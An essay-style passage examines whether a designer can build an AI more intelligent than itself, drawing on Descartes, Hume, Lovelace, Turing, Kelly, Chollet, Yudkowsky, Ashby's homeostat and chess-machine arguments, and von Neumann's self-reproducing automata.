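# Whether a Less Intelligent Designer Can Build an Artificial Intelligence Smarter Than Humans

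## The question, and the claim that nothing can build its intellectual superior

Artificial intelligence is superhuman when it performs better than the best humans. It may be narrow, limited to a named domain such as chess, or general, covering nearly all intellectual work. Narrow superhuman performance dates back at least to 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. As of December 2026, it extends well into research. Mukunda recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the 1930s. AI companies also use AI models for much of their own programming and research, though they still need people for this work.

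Many people nevertheless think that machines cannot become more intelligent than humans in general, and one common reason concerns the makers: nothing can build something more intelligent than itself. This is the designer-limit claim. A "designer" here is whoever or whatever sets up the process that produces a new system, be it a person, a team or another machine. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

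1. No designer can build something more intelligent than itself.
2. Humans are the designers of AI, or the designers of whatever machine designs it.
3. So no AI can be more intelligent than humans.

The second half of premise 2 covers the case where humans have a machine design the AI. If premise 1 is true, this doesn't help, because the machine is no smarter than its human makers and whatever it builds is no smarter than it is. The argument is valid, so its success depends on premise 1. Opponents reply that a designer can set up a process of search, learning and testing that gradually produces something smarter than the designer.

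It is hard to know how many people hold the designer-limit claim. In the survey reported in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), 62% of subjects thought AI could become smarter than the smartest human. A sizeable minority did not, though not necessarily because they held the designer-limit claim. One likely source of the claim is a misunderstanding of how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) found that 45% of respondents believed a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% believed it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% knew that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. If a machine could only return what people had stored in it, it could hardly know anything that people did not, and something close to the designer-limit claim would follow.

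### Causes, ships and engines

The idea is much older than computers. In *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes took it as obvious that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, since the thing can get its reality only from its cause. He concluded that the more perfect cannot arise from the less perfect. In his view, only something that contains everything found in a stone can produce a stone, and only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can warm a cold object. Descartes used the principle in a proof of God's existence, but replacing "reality" with "intelligence" gives premise 1.

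The substitution is harder to justify than it looks. Descartes's scale of reality has only three levels: qualities, finite substances, and the infinite substance, God. A programmer and a program smarter than the programmer would both seem to belong among finite things. Descartes also wrote of the *total* cause, and a designer is only part of the total cause of a machine. Training data, years of computation and the results of thousands of tests are causes too. Someone could accept the whole principle and still believe that a designer, together with these other causes, had produced a machine smarter than the designer.

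A related inference is that an excellent work must have an excellent maker. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes compares the world to a vast machine and infers an author with faculties "proportioned to the grandeur of the work". Philo replies that we might admire a ship and think highly of its carpenter, then find "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved over many ages of trial and correction. The example shows that a good work doesn't require an equally clever maker, because most of the cleverness in the ship came from those accumulated trials. It doesn't refute premise 1, since the carpenter has not built a mind.

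The philosopher Dennett, in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, describes a common assumption behind the claim that nothing can build its intellectual superior: "it always takes a big, fancy, smart thing to create a lesser thing." He thinks that many people, perhaps most, find this obvious, and that Darwin showed it to be false. One early critic of Darwin was outraged at the implication that one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett cheerfully accepts the implication, and sees the same outrage in later attacks on the idea that people could build real intelligence.

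The computing version of this claim comes from Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have quoted this ever since as a limit on what machines can do. But her notes also allowed that the engine might work out results no human had managed to calculate, provided someone knew the series of operations to go through. She limited the machine to methods people know, which can still produce results nobody expected.

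Turing (1950) gave the best-known reply to Lovelace's remark. He pointed out that her evidence gave her no reason to believe machines could think for themselves, but did not show that they could not. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough speed and storage and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other machine that works in discrete steps, including one that thought for itself, if such a machine is possible. Turing also rejected the complaint that machines never surprise us, saying that they frequently surprised him. He thought the complaint rested on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A person can know the rules of chess, for example, and still lose because they did not foresee where a move would lead.

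Turing also noticed that learning complicates Lovelace's wording, because the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Such a teacher knows how to order the machine to learn, but may not know how to do what the machine ends up doing. The slogan conflates these two kinds of knowledge.

### Kelly's paradox and Chollet's record

The writer Kevin Kelly gives the fullest everyday statement of the worry in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published in The Technium. He asks where the extra intelligence would come from if people made intelligences greater than their own, since it surely could not come from "our relative dumbness". Puppets don't breathe and statues don't reproduce, and from such cases people have come to think that something is always lost between the maker and the thing made.

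Kelly then gives counterexamples. People have built machines that run faster than they do, and schoolchildren carry calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be. Natural selection, a dumb process governed by "the single yes/no of death", produced human minds. Kelly calls this "up-creation" and is sure that it happens, but he is unsure whether humans can create minds greater than their own. A frog will never invent a mind greater than its own, and a chimpanzee probably won't either, so up-creation of minds by minds seems to require some threshold of intelligence. People assume that humanity has crossed it, but Kelly thinks they may be confusing the ability to imagine a superior mind with the ability to make one.

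Kelly's position is more careful than the claim that nothing can build its intellectual superior, since it allows that some minds could. It rests on evidence, and the evidence has since changed. Kelly found the record of AI "negative and bleak", with Deep Blue the only hopeful sign, and he discounted even that because Kasparov was rattled by a move so brilliant that he suspected a human was behind it. That seems a poor reason, since the programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, however human the move looked. The part of Kelly's doubt that still holds is that one success in building a smarter mind would not show that every smarter mind can be built.

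François Chollet, the creator of the programming framework Keras, also appealed to the record. In an essay against the intelligence explosion (I. J. Good's name for runaway growth as machines design better machines), he wrote that no intelligent entity we know of "has ever designed anything smarter than itself" (quoted by the blog Morning Coffee). He also wrote that a single human brain cannot do so, in a passage cited in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018). Chollet still expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time. He denied only that the resulting AIs could then build AI greater than themselves.

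So a good deal depends on who the designer is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that Chollet's conclusion needs something like the premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilization that has worked hard at it. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. After three days of playing Go against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge that generations of human players had built up. Anyone who thinks designing AI is an exception has to explain why.

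Yudkowsky's examples refute the general premise that nothing can build its intellectual superior, but they don't establish that designing an AI is like playing Go, where the rules determine who has won. The record Chollet cites is also weak evidence, because every achievement was unprecedented the first time.

### What the claim would have to mean

Much of Premise 1's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "build", which Dennett illustrates with a thought experiment. Dr. Frankenstein constructs a robot, Spakesheare, which writes a play, *Spamlet*. If the finished text was already in the robot's memory, Frankenstein wrote the play and the robot is a fancy word processor. But if Frankenstein gave the robot artificial memories, a desire to write a play, and the means to generate and criticize drafts, without foreseeing the result, then most of the design work took place inside Spakesheare. Frankenstein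 could claim that work as his own only if he had anticipated every step, which Dennett thinks would take a miracle.

Frankenstein designed a product in the stored-text case and a process that found one in the other. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about products, because nobody can write out, line by line, a proof that they cannot find. Someone who sets up a process instead needs to know how to generate candidates and how to tell when one is good. The intuition about puppets and statues is irrelevant to whether someone with that much knowledge can end up with a product beyond their own powers.

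"More intelligent" needs the same scrutiny. If it means better in at least one intellectual domain, premise 1 is false, because a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than the people who designed it. The defender can fairly narrow the claim to general intelligence, but must then give some reason why general ability should differ from arithmetic, chess and Go. Definitions of superhuman AI also vary in how much they require. The research group AI Impacts (2022) counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if together they match humans at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, which is a lower bar than beating the best humans at nearly everything.

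People also confuse "possible in principle", "feasible in practice" and "soon". AI Impacts argues that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible, starting from the fact that human brains are physical objects with human-level intelligence. It adds that even this starting point needs care, because no single brain performs at the level of every other brain on every task. Even if superhuman AI is physically possible, a particular designer may be unable to build it. Human minds are possible, for example, but no frog will ever build one. The designer-limit claim is about what is possible in principle, so even if it is false, superhuman AI might still be too hard or too expensive for humans to build, or centuries away.

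### Two places to start

A "less intelligent starting point" can mean humans, who build a system that surpasses them, or a program well below human level, which improves itself or is improved by others until it surpasses humans. In practice the two overlap, since people now use AI to help build AI.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it, or its successors, better at producing further improvements. A seed AI, a term Yudkowsky coined in 1998, is a starting system able to begin that process. Writers disagree about how capable a seed has to be. *Seed AI*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reaches human level and perhaps goes beyond it. Chollet described a seed that already slightly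 surpasses humans at general problem-solving, and Yudkowsky accepted that as more or less what he had meant.

The designer-limit claim would stop the process at a different point for each seed. Chollet's seed must be more intelligent than humans, so the claim would prevent humans from building it and the recursion would never begin. The wiki's seed can be much less intelligent than humans, and nobody thinks building that is impossible, but the program must then design its more intelligent successors. Premise 1 covers all designers, including this program, so if it is true, the program cannot produce a successor even slightly more intelligent than itself, and the series stops at its first step, far below human level.

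### The argument for getting there by steps

The opposing argument has four steps, and each raises a question of its own.

1. **A designer can improve a weak system a little.** The puzzle is Kelly's: where does the improvement come from, if the designer did not already have it to give? The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby answered in the 1950s that a machine can select better than its designer can. Evolution and machine learning suggest further answers. On the other side stand arguments that a program can never yield more information than someone put into it.

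2. **Something in the process can detect the improvement.** This is the job of the evaluator, which may be a game result, a proof checker, a test or a human judge. Chess supplies its own verdicts. For a new scientific theory, or a plan for a company, the judge may be weaker than the system under judgment, and it is much less clear how such a judge can tell better from merely more persuasive.

3. **The process can repeat the step.** An improved system might be better at making the next improvement, as Good and later the philosopher David Chalmers argued in their versions of the case, or it might only be a harder thing to improve. Mukunda, whose commentary opens with the Navier-Stokes result, is sceptical on a ground of this sort: the more one knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. How far AI systems already contribute to building their successors is a matter of fact, and people can measure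 it.

4. **Nothing stops the series at human level.** Steps 1 to 3 do not guarantee this. A series in which each gain is half the size of the one before can go on forever without the total ever reaching twice the first gain, and if that total lies below human level, so does everything the series produces. There might also be a theorem against it, and some authors have offered proofs that no machine can design a more intelligent one. Human level would be an odd place for a barrier, given that it marks where one species' evolution happens to have got to, but oddness is not a proof that the barrier is absent.

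## How a designer can build a machine that selects better than the designer

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist who became a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In the 1950s he wrote two papers on whether people can build machines that solve problems too hard for their builders. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) imagined a critic who holds the designer-limit claim. The critic argues that somebody has to design the machine, so "it can select only what he has made it to select" and can do no more than its designer can. Ashby thought this argument plausible and answered it carefully.

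The critic talks about selection because Ashby had already argued that solving a problem always means selecting from possibilities. In one intelligence test, a child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe, and then has to name the one the tester has covered. The child must pick one word out of all possible words. Ashby thought the same of social problems, where people have to choose from the many ways of organizing a society one that feeds a growing population or keeps international friction low.

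Ashby also thought that coming up with possibilities is easy. A child can doodle cos²x + sin²x = 1 without knowing any trigonometry. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could have been any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. Ashby calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, the equation appears more than 100,000 times a second in every cubic centimetre of air. The doodling child lacks the ability to throw out false equations, which turn up just as readily. Ashby wrote that with some mathematical experience, the child becomes "not more but less productive".

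The air example works only because the equation is short. At the same rate, a particular statement of 26 symbols would turn up in that cubic centimetre about once in several billion years. So possibilities are easy to generate, but the right one may take a very long time to appear. Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to this problem.

### Selection in two stages

Ashby answered the critic with an analogy to physical power. Medieval engineers knew about levers, cogs and pulleys, and he imagined them saying that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. Yet a single stoker shovelling coal can keep all the wheels of a factory turning. This doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because burning coal releases energy that was already in it, which can be far more than the stoker spends lifting it.

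By this analogy, a designer should use a small amount of selection to obtain something that will do most of the selecting. Ashby's examples are a gardener who chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil, and company directors who appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. These examples also show the flaw in the critic's phrase "what he has made it to select". The gardener has made the sieve select stones above a certain size, but has not picked out the individual stones and may never have looked at them.

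Information theory measures selection in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. Ashby supposed that he needed a plumber and knew only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000 entries, which takes 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit choice determined the 15.6-bit selection, and he counted this as amplification.

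The secretary need not be any cleverer than Ashby, because the directory already paired each name with its number and Ashby already knew which name to ask for. Most of the 15.6 bits came from the directory, much as most of the factory's energy came from the coal. The example therefore supports the modest conclusion that the amount of selection a designer puts in does not limit the amount that comes out, provided that something else supplies the difference. Ashby (1961) accepted this condition, writing in *What Is an Intelligent Machine?* that neither brains nor computers can select better than chance except by receiving and processing information.

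A machine that is supposed to outdo its designer needs something to play the part of the coal, and a list of answers that the designer wrote down, like the finished play in the memory of Dennett's robot, can't do that. In the kind of amplifier that Krippendorff describes in *Intelligence Amplification*, one part of the machine generates options and another picks among them, using a criterion that comes from outside. The two parts exchange information until an option satisfies the criterion. The designer has to supply the criterion and the machinery, but does not need to know the full range of options.

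### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a small machine that worked this way by the time of these papers. He called it the homeostat, made it mostly from surplus Royal Air Force bomb-control switchgear, and presented it in 1948. He meant it to illustrate the hypothesis of his *Design for a Brain* (1952), that the nervous system is a mechanism and still adapts.

*Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) describes the homeostat, which had four boxes. A magnet turned on a pivot on top of each box, and its position determined the current that the box sent to the other three, so the magnets all pushed one another. The direction and strength of the pushes depended on a stepping switch in each box. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four had 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers.

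Ashby wanted all four magnets to rest near the centre. If one swung too far, a relay moved a switch to a new position, which changed how the boxes affected one another. The switching continued until the machine reached a combination of switch positions that held all the magnets near the centre. Ashby's colleagues would rewire the machine, reverse its currents or interfere with the magnets, and then watch it go through new combinations until it settled again.

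Ashby supplied a large set of combinations and a way of detecting failure, without foreseeing which combinations would work. Finding one particular combination among 390,625 would take 18.6 bits of selection. The real figure must have been lower, since more than one combination could work. If one in a hundred did, for instance, it was 6.6 bits.

He also proved a theorem about such systems. Suppose a selector changes its setting at every step where some condition fails, and keeps its setting whenever the condition holds. If the whole system comes to permanent rest, the condition must hold, because otherwise the selector would still be changing its setting. Ashby concluded that systems built like this "are not bounded by the powers of their designers".

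That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which applies only if the system comes to rest. The theorem does not guarantee that the system ever will, or that it will do so within the lifetime of the universe. A homeostat that searched forever would be as consistent with the theorem as one that settled in a minute. The theorem does establish that the designer can specify a condition without knowing what will satisfy it, and can trust that whatever the machine settles on will satisfy it.

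In March 1952 Ashby presented the homeostat in New York at one of the Macy conferences, small meetings where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. The engineer Julian Bigelow said that the machine "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what", and asked why finding an equilibrium at random should count as learning. If you keep banging a box with a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom, he said, the ball will eventually fall out, and by Ashby's standard the box has learned something. The logician Walter Pitts replied that the homeostat was "a bit better than that".

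Bigelow's box does select in Ashby's sense, but so does a garden sieve, which means selection alone is no sign of intelligence. Selection becomes interesting when the condition is hard to satisfy and nobody could have picked out the answer directly. The homeostat only keeps four magnets near the centre, and nobody would call it more intelligent than Ashby. He needed a harder condition to get a machine that beats its designer at something.

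### A chess player with better judgment than its designer

Ashby used chess to test whether a machine can show more design than its designer put in. His paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* appeared in 1952, and he raised the question at the same Macy conference, in a discussion that Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists separately from the homeostat talk as "Mechanical Chess Player". Roger Conant reprinted the paper in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), and the introduction to the reprint connects it with the Argument from Design, the argument for God's existence that Hume's Philo attacked with his example of the ship. That argument relies on the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine cannot exceed its designer in this way.

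He set aside chess machines that win only by calculating further ahead than their designers. If the designer can look three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead too. Both must then judge whether the resulting position is good, and the machine can win consistently only if it judges better. To do so, it needs better rules than any the designer could give it for judging things like how much a bishop is worth or how dangerous an exposed king is.

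Ashby proposed letting a random source vary these rules. The machine keeps its current rules when it wins, and breaks them up and tries others when it loses. The homeostat works the same way, except that its test is whether the magnets are centred rather than whether a game is won. The designer has to know the rules of chess, including what counts as checkmate, but not what good judgment in chess consists of.

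Bigelow and the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information, so a random source cannot give the machine anything its designer left out. They also said that strategy cannot be separated from analysis, which would mean that a player cannot outplay an opponent without calculating further than the opponent does.

They were right about randomness. A noise source unconnected to chess carries no information about which rules of judgment are good. Random search is also no better than going through the options in order. If one option in N works and there is no hint as to which, going through them in a fixed order takes about N/2 tests on average, while drawing them at random, with repeats allowed, takes about N. Ashby noted in his journal after the conference that Bigelow had been very insistent on this point, and filed it under "Searching random versus systematic".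 Ashby's homeostat was hardly random, since the numbers in its switches were fixed from the start.

But the objection doesn't damage the proposal, because the information comes from the games. Each win or loss depends on how good the rules were, so a machine that keeps or discards rules based on the results receives information about chess that its designer may never have had. The random source only saves the designer from having to think up the candidates. Monte Carlo tree search, a later technique for game-playing programs, is an example. As Nautilus explains in *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, the program plays out many games from a given move, with moves that may be random and with little strategy on either side, and rates the move more highly if more of those games end in a win. Even when the moves are random and contain no knowledge of chess, the results contain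 some, because the rules of chess determine who won.

The number of games limits how much the machine can learn from their results. Leaving draws aside, one result carries at most one bit, so a thousand games provide at most a thousand bits about how to judge positions. The real amount is often much smaller. If a beginner machine loses 99 games out of 100, a result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the losses are predictable. Ashby similarly pointed out that in search generally, yes-or-no signals are most efficient when the two answers are equally likely. A machine of this kind would therefore learn fastest against opponents of about its own strength.

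Results are also noisy. Taken literally, Ashby's scheme would discard a set of rules after its first loss. Rules that win 60% of their games would last two and a half games on average, and rules that win 20% would last one and a quarter. The machine would therefore spend twice as long with the good rules as with the bad ones, which is only a small improvement. To do better, it would have to keep score over many games before deciding whether to discard a set of rules. Even over 400 games between equal players, luck typically moves the score by about 2.5 percentage points, so a new set of rules that won 55% would be only just distinguishable from a lucky one.

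The objection about strategy and analysis is right in principle. Chess is finite, so a complete analysis would settle the value of every position, and any rule of judgment only approximates the result. But no player can carry out that analysis. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, called a complete analysis of checkers impossible for humans and saw no reason to think it the best policy against an opponent with the same limitations. Expert players and game-playing machines depend on strategic evaluations instead. Two players who both look three moves ahead can differ a great deal in how well they evaluate the resulting positions, and Ashby wanted to exploit that difference.

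Bigelow and Wiesner could still say that rules learned from thousands of games are a kind of stored analysis, since the machine has in effect tried many lines of play beforehand. I think that is true of the rules, but it only explains where the machine's judgment came from, and that judgment could still be better than the designer's. Programs later learned to beat their makers, which settled the practical question in Ashby's favour.

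So the extra design comes from the environment, which for a chess machine means the rules of the game and the opponents it meets. Conant concludes in the introduction that the true designer of such a machine is the explicit designer together with the environment. In a passage that Shalizi quotes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby likewise says that an animal's genes provide a mechanism and the environment acts on it until the animal fits that environment.

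A defender of the designer-limit claim might reply that the machine still has no more design than its *total* designer. If chess itself counts as one of the designers, that principle is as harmless as Descartes's, because a mediocre player can still build a machine that plays brilliantly.

### What the search costs

Even so, the machine might take far too long. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. An economic plan could have this form, with components such as the ratio of coal to oil production and the level of investment in heavy industry. If the only possible test is to try a complete plan and see whether it works, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ plans to try. Testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A device that tested a million plans every microsecond would still take about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby called practically no change.

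Now suppose the process can settle each component separately. It tries up to 100 values for the coal-to-oil ratio, keeps the right one, and moves on to investment. That takes at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one a second. A bicycle lock is a smaller example. With four dials of ten digits, a thief may have to try 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough.

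Ashby also gave a lower bound on the number of tests needed. The most efficient test would halve the remaining possibilities each time, as in a guessing game where the answer to every guess is "higher" or "lower". Finding one possibility among N then takes about log₂ N tests, the number of binary digits needed to write the solution down. For the 1,000 components, this is only 6,644 tests.

Most real problems lie somewhere between these extremes, with components that interact in groups. Extending Ashby's example to such cases shows how much depends on the size of the groups:

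| How the process can test the 1,000 components | Most tests needed | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| All together | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | more than 10¹⁹⁸⁶ years |
| In 100 separate groups of ten | 10²² | about 300 million years |
| In 250 separate groups of four | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 7 hours |
| One at a time | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| By questions that halve the possibilities | 6,644 | less than a hundredth of a second |

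A search that takes an afternoon when parts depend on each other in groups of four would take millions of years with groups of ten. Faster computers help when the groups are moderate in size, but they make no useful difference when every part depends on every other part.

Ashby argued that the worst case is rare, because most problems have structure that a search can use. Parts of a system often affect one another only weakly or occasionally, so a searcher can deal with them more or less separately. Small changes also often have small effects. An aircraft designer who alters a wing slightly can expect its performance to change slightly, and can improve it step by step towards the best shape without testing every shape. In chess, by contrast, moving a rook one square may turn a won position into a lost one, so Ashby thought chess was a poor test for a mechanical brain.

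Past experience also helps. In one of Ashby's examples, a random search for acceptable squares on a board takes about 3.6 trials on average, but only about 2.4 if the searcher knows that the acceptable squares lie in chequered blocks. In a 1961 journal entry indexed under *Chess*, he wrote that knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can shorten a search "fabulously".

His own chess calculation shows how easy it is to miss structure. He supposed that each side has ten men with about six moves each, and estimated that two moves by each player give about 6⁴⁰ possibilities. A machine checking a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. But this is the number for a game in which each side moves all ten men at once. A chess player moves one man per turn and so has about 60 options. Four turns then give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the same machine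 could check in 13 seconds.

A search can do better than chance only if the environment has structure that the searcher can use. Ashby wrote in his journal for 1953 that if the environment has no constraints, the brain can do nothing better than search at random. (Later "no free lunch" theorems made a related idea precise.) He met the difficulty in practice with DAMS, a larger machine he built after the homeostat. It was supposed to keep the adaptations it had already made while other parts went on searching. At one point he gave up on designing it in detail, joined the parts at random and hoped that it would organize itself. According to Malapi-Nelson, he watched it for two years and it never became stable. One failed machine doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that a machine with a random source and a stopping rule can keep searching without ever settling.

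### What the problem has to provide

For Ashby's method to produce something beyond the designer's powers in a reasonable time, the machine must be able to generate a good answer, and it must get feedback that depends on how good its attempts are. Unless the number of possibilities is small, the feedback must also give partial credit, so that an attempt that is half right scores higher than one that is entirely wrong. The homeostat did not need partial credit because it had fewer than 400,000 combinations, but a search through 100¹⁰⁰⁰ plans would need it.

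A chess game ends with a clear result, although the result doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. Trials are much harder to run on the social problems that Ashby most wanted to solve. As an example, he set the goal of finding an organization of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would be connected to the real economy and would reject one state of it after another until one met these conditions, so people would have to live through the failures. If each trial took a year, 1,000 independent components would need up to 100,000 years, and even the theoretical minimum of 6,644 answers would take longer than recorded history.

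Ashby's remedy was to search in a model. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper because they had an excellent theory of how planets move. Searching the sky with a telescope might have taken a lifetime. Nobody had a comparable theory of the economy in 1956, and a machine that searches in a bad model will find plans that work in the model but may fail in practice. An evaluator can also fail because the stated conditions leave out something people care about.

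The argument is less conclusive about general intelligence. Conant claimed only that amplifying selection amplifies intelligence "to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection". Even if all intelligent action is selection, someone has to decide which problem to work on, which possibilities to consider and what counts as success. Ashby made those decisions for the homeostat. A machine with general intelligence would have to make many of them itself, in areas where, unlike in a game, no rule defines success.

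Ashby could answer that choosing a problem or a criterion is also a selection, so another machine could do it in the same way. He seems to have had something like this in mind in 1954, when he wrote in his journal that further orders of feedback could provide every improvement his basic system needed. A layer that adjusts the criteria of the layer below could work in principle, but it would need its own verdicts on which criteria lead to good results, and these are likely to be slower and harder to obtain than the result of a chess game. Ashby's two papers don't explain how to get such verdicts, though they give no reason to think it impossible.

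## How simple makers can produce more complex things: von Neumann's automata and evolution

Ashby's homeostat could change its settings but not its parts. In September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He asked whether a machine could build another more complicated than itself, and found two convincing but contradictory answers.

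Factories suggest that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. If machine A can build machine B, then A must somehow contain a complete description of B, as well as the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A therefore has everything that B has and more, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the parts people make with it. Living things suggest otherwise, because they produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become far more complicated over time. Von Neumann returned to the puzzle in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He said that anyone can get into either state of mind in a minute and find its conclusion obvious.

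The factory argument is the designer-limit claim with complexity in place of intelligence. Complexity and intelligence are closer here than they sound, because by "complication" von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things". In this sense, the most complicated object is the one that can do the most difficult things. He admitted that he could not define or measure this, and counted parts as a crude substitute.

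Von Neumann's solution was that the answer depends on the machine's size. Below some minimum number of parts, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can build others as complex as itself or more so, and those can do the same. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but he never worked it out. The only design he developed in detail was a pattern of cells on a grid. According to Taylor and Dorin's history *From Idea to Reality*, the machine and its description would take up about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

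Bacteria reproduce without getting simpler, so they are past von Neumann's critical size. That size, whatever its exact value, is therefore far below the human level.

### A constructor that can build more than itself

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, muscles that contract, switches that pass on signals, and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. The machine has three units. A builder reads the description of a machine from a tape and assembles that machine out of the parts. A copier duplicates tapes, and a controller makes the other two work in the right order. The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin writes the three units together as u₀, and the tape that describes a machine m as d(m). Given such a tape, u₀ goes through three steps:

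1. The copier turns the tape d(m) into two identical tapes.
2. The builder assembles m, using up one of the tapes as it goes.
3. The controller attaches the other tape to m and sets the pair free.

In symbols:

u₀ + d(m) → m + d(m)

The machine m can be anything that someone can describe on a tape, including u₀ itself. In that case the result is self-reproduction:

u₀ + d(u₀) → u₀ + d(u₀)

The parent ends up without a tape, but Burks points out that it can keep one if the copier makes three copies instead of two.

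Von Neumann's machine uses its tape in two ways. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The tape therefore only has to describe u₀, because the copier gives the offspring its own tape. Without copying, the tape would also have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on forever.

Now add some extra machinery, x, to the description:

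u₀ + d(u₀ + x) → (u₀ + x) + d(u₀ + x)

The offspring has all of its parent's machinery, plus x. It also contains a working u₀ and carries a tape describing itself, so it can reproduce too. Further changes to the tape could add y and then z. Nobody has to redesign the builder, because it can already read any description. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, thought that biology had since confirmed this picture. As organisms evolve, their basic biochemical machinery stays much the same while their genetic instructions grow.

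The factory argument was right that a maker needs both a description and the equipment to carry it out, but wrong that the maker always keeps the equipment and hands over only the finished product, as a machine tool does. Von Neumann's machine passes on both the equipment and the description, so complexity doesn't have to decrease from one generation to the next. The description is also on a tape separate from the builder, so the builder can make something more complex than itself if it gets a longer tape.

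Von Neumann thought this complexity came from the tape, which describes the machine to be built. The description of a machine is as complex as the machine, he said, so a more complicated product needs a more complicated tape. He compared his builder with Turing's universal machine, which can imitate a machine twice its size and complexity if it has a description of that machine to follow. He thought this was no more mysterious than being able to use a dictionary and a grammar.

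### Where the longer tape comes from

The construction proves that no law of logic limits machines to building simpler ones. Paths lead from u₀ to machines of any complexity, and every machine along the way can reproduce. McMullin considers this the real achievement, and self-reproduction mainly a means to it. Taylor and Dorin agree that von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems.

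But somebody or something has to write d(u₀ + x). If an engineer writes it, the engineer must already know how to make x, so a defender of the designer-limit claim can say that nothing has exceeded its designer. Von Neumann's alternative was random change. Suppose the machine already carries some extra machinery, and an accident alters one element of its tape. If the change falls in the description of u₀, the offspring will probably be sterile. If it falls in the description of the extra machinery, the offspring will have different extra machinery and will pass it on. No one needs to have thought of this inheritable mutation beforehand.

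Most such accidents would be harmful. If u₀ takes 100,000 symbols to describe and the extra machinery takes 5,000, about 95% of single random changes will fall in the description of u₀. Von Neumann also left out fuel and energy, and Taylor and Dorin add that his design could not maintain itself, so outside damage could easily ruin it. A real machine built to this plan might well break down before it had many descendants.

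Nothing in the construction makes an increase in complexity likely, either. A machine with extra parts takes longer to build, so unless those parts help it survive or reproduce, its simpler relatives will outnumber it. Extra parts also don't necessarily make a machine more intelligent. In the formula, u₀ would build x equally faithfully whether x was a chess-playing machine or a heap of girders welded together at random. Von Neumann had planned to ask whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, but he noted that a useful answer would require a clearer definition of "efficiency".

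In 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first computer experiments in artificial evolution on a machine belonging to von Neumann's group at Princeton. His organisms were whole numbers in a row of squares. In the simplest version, which he had worked through by hand, each number copied itself into a square some distance away, and when two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them. The numbers reproduced, mutated and adapted to some extent, but Barricelli concluded that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

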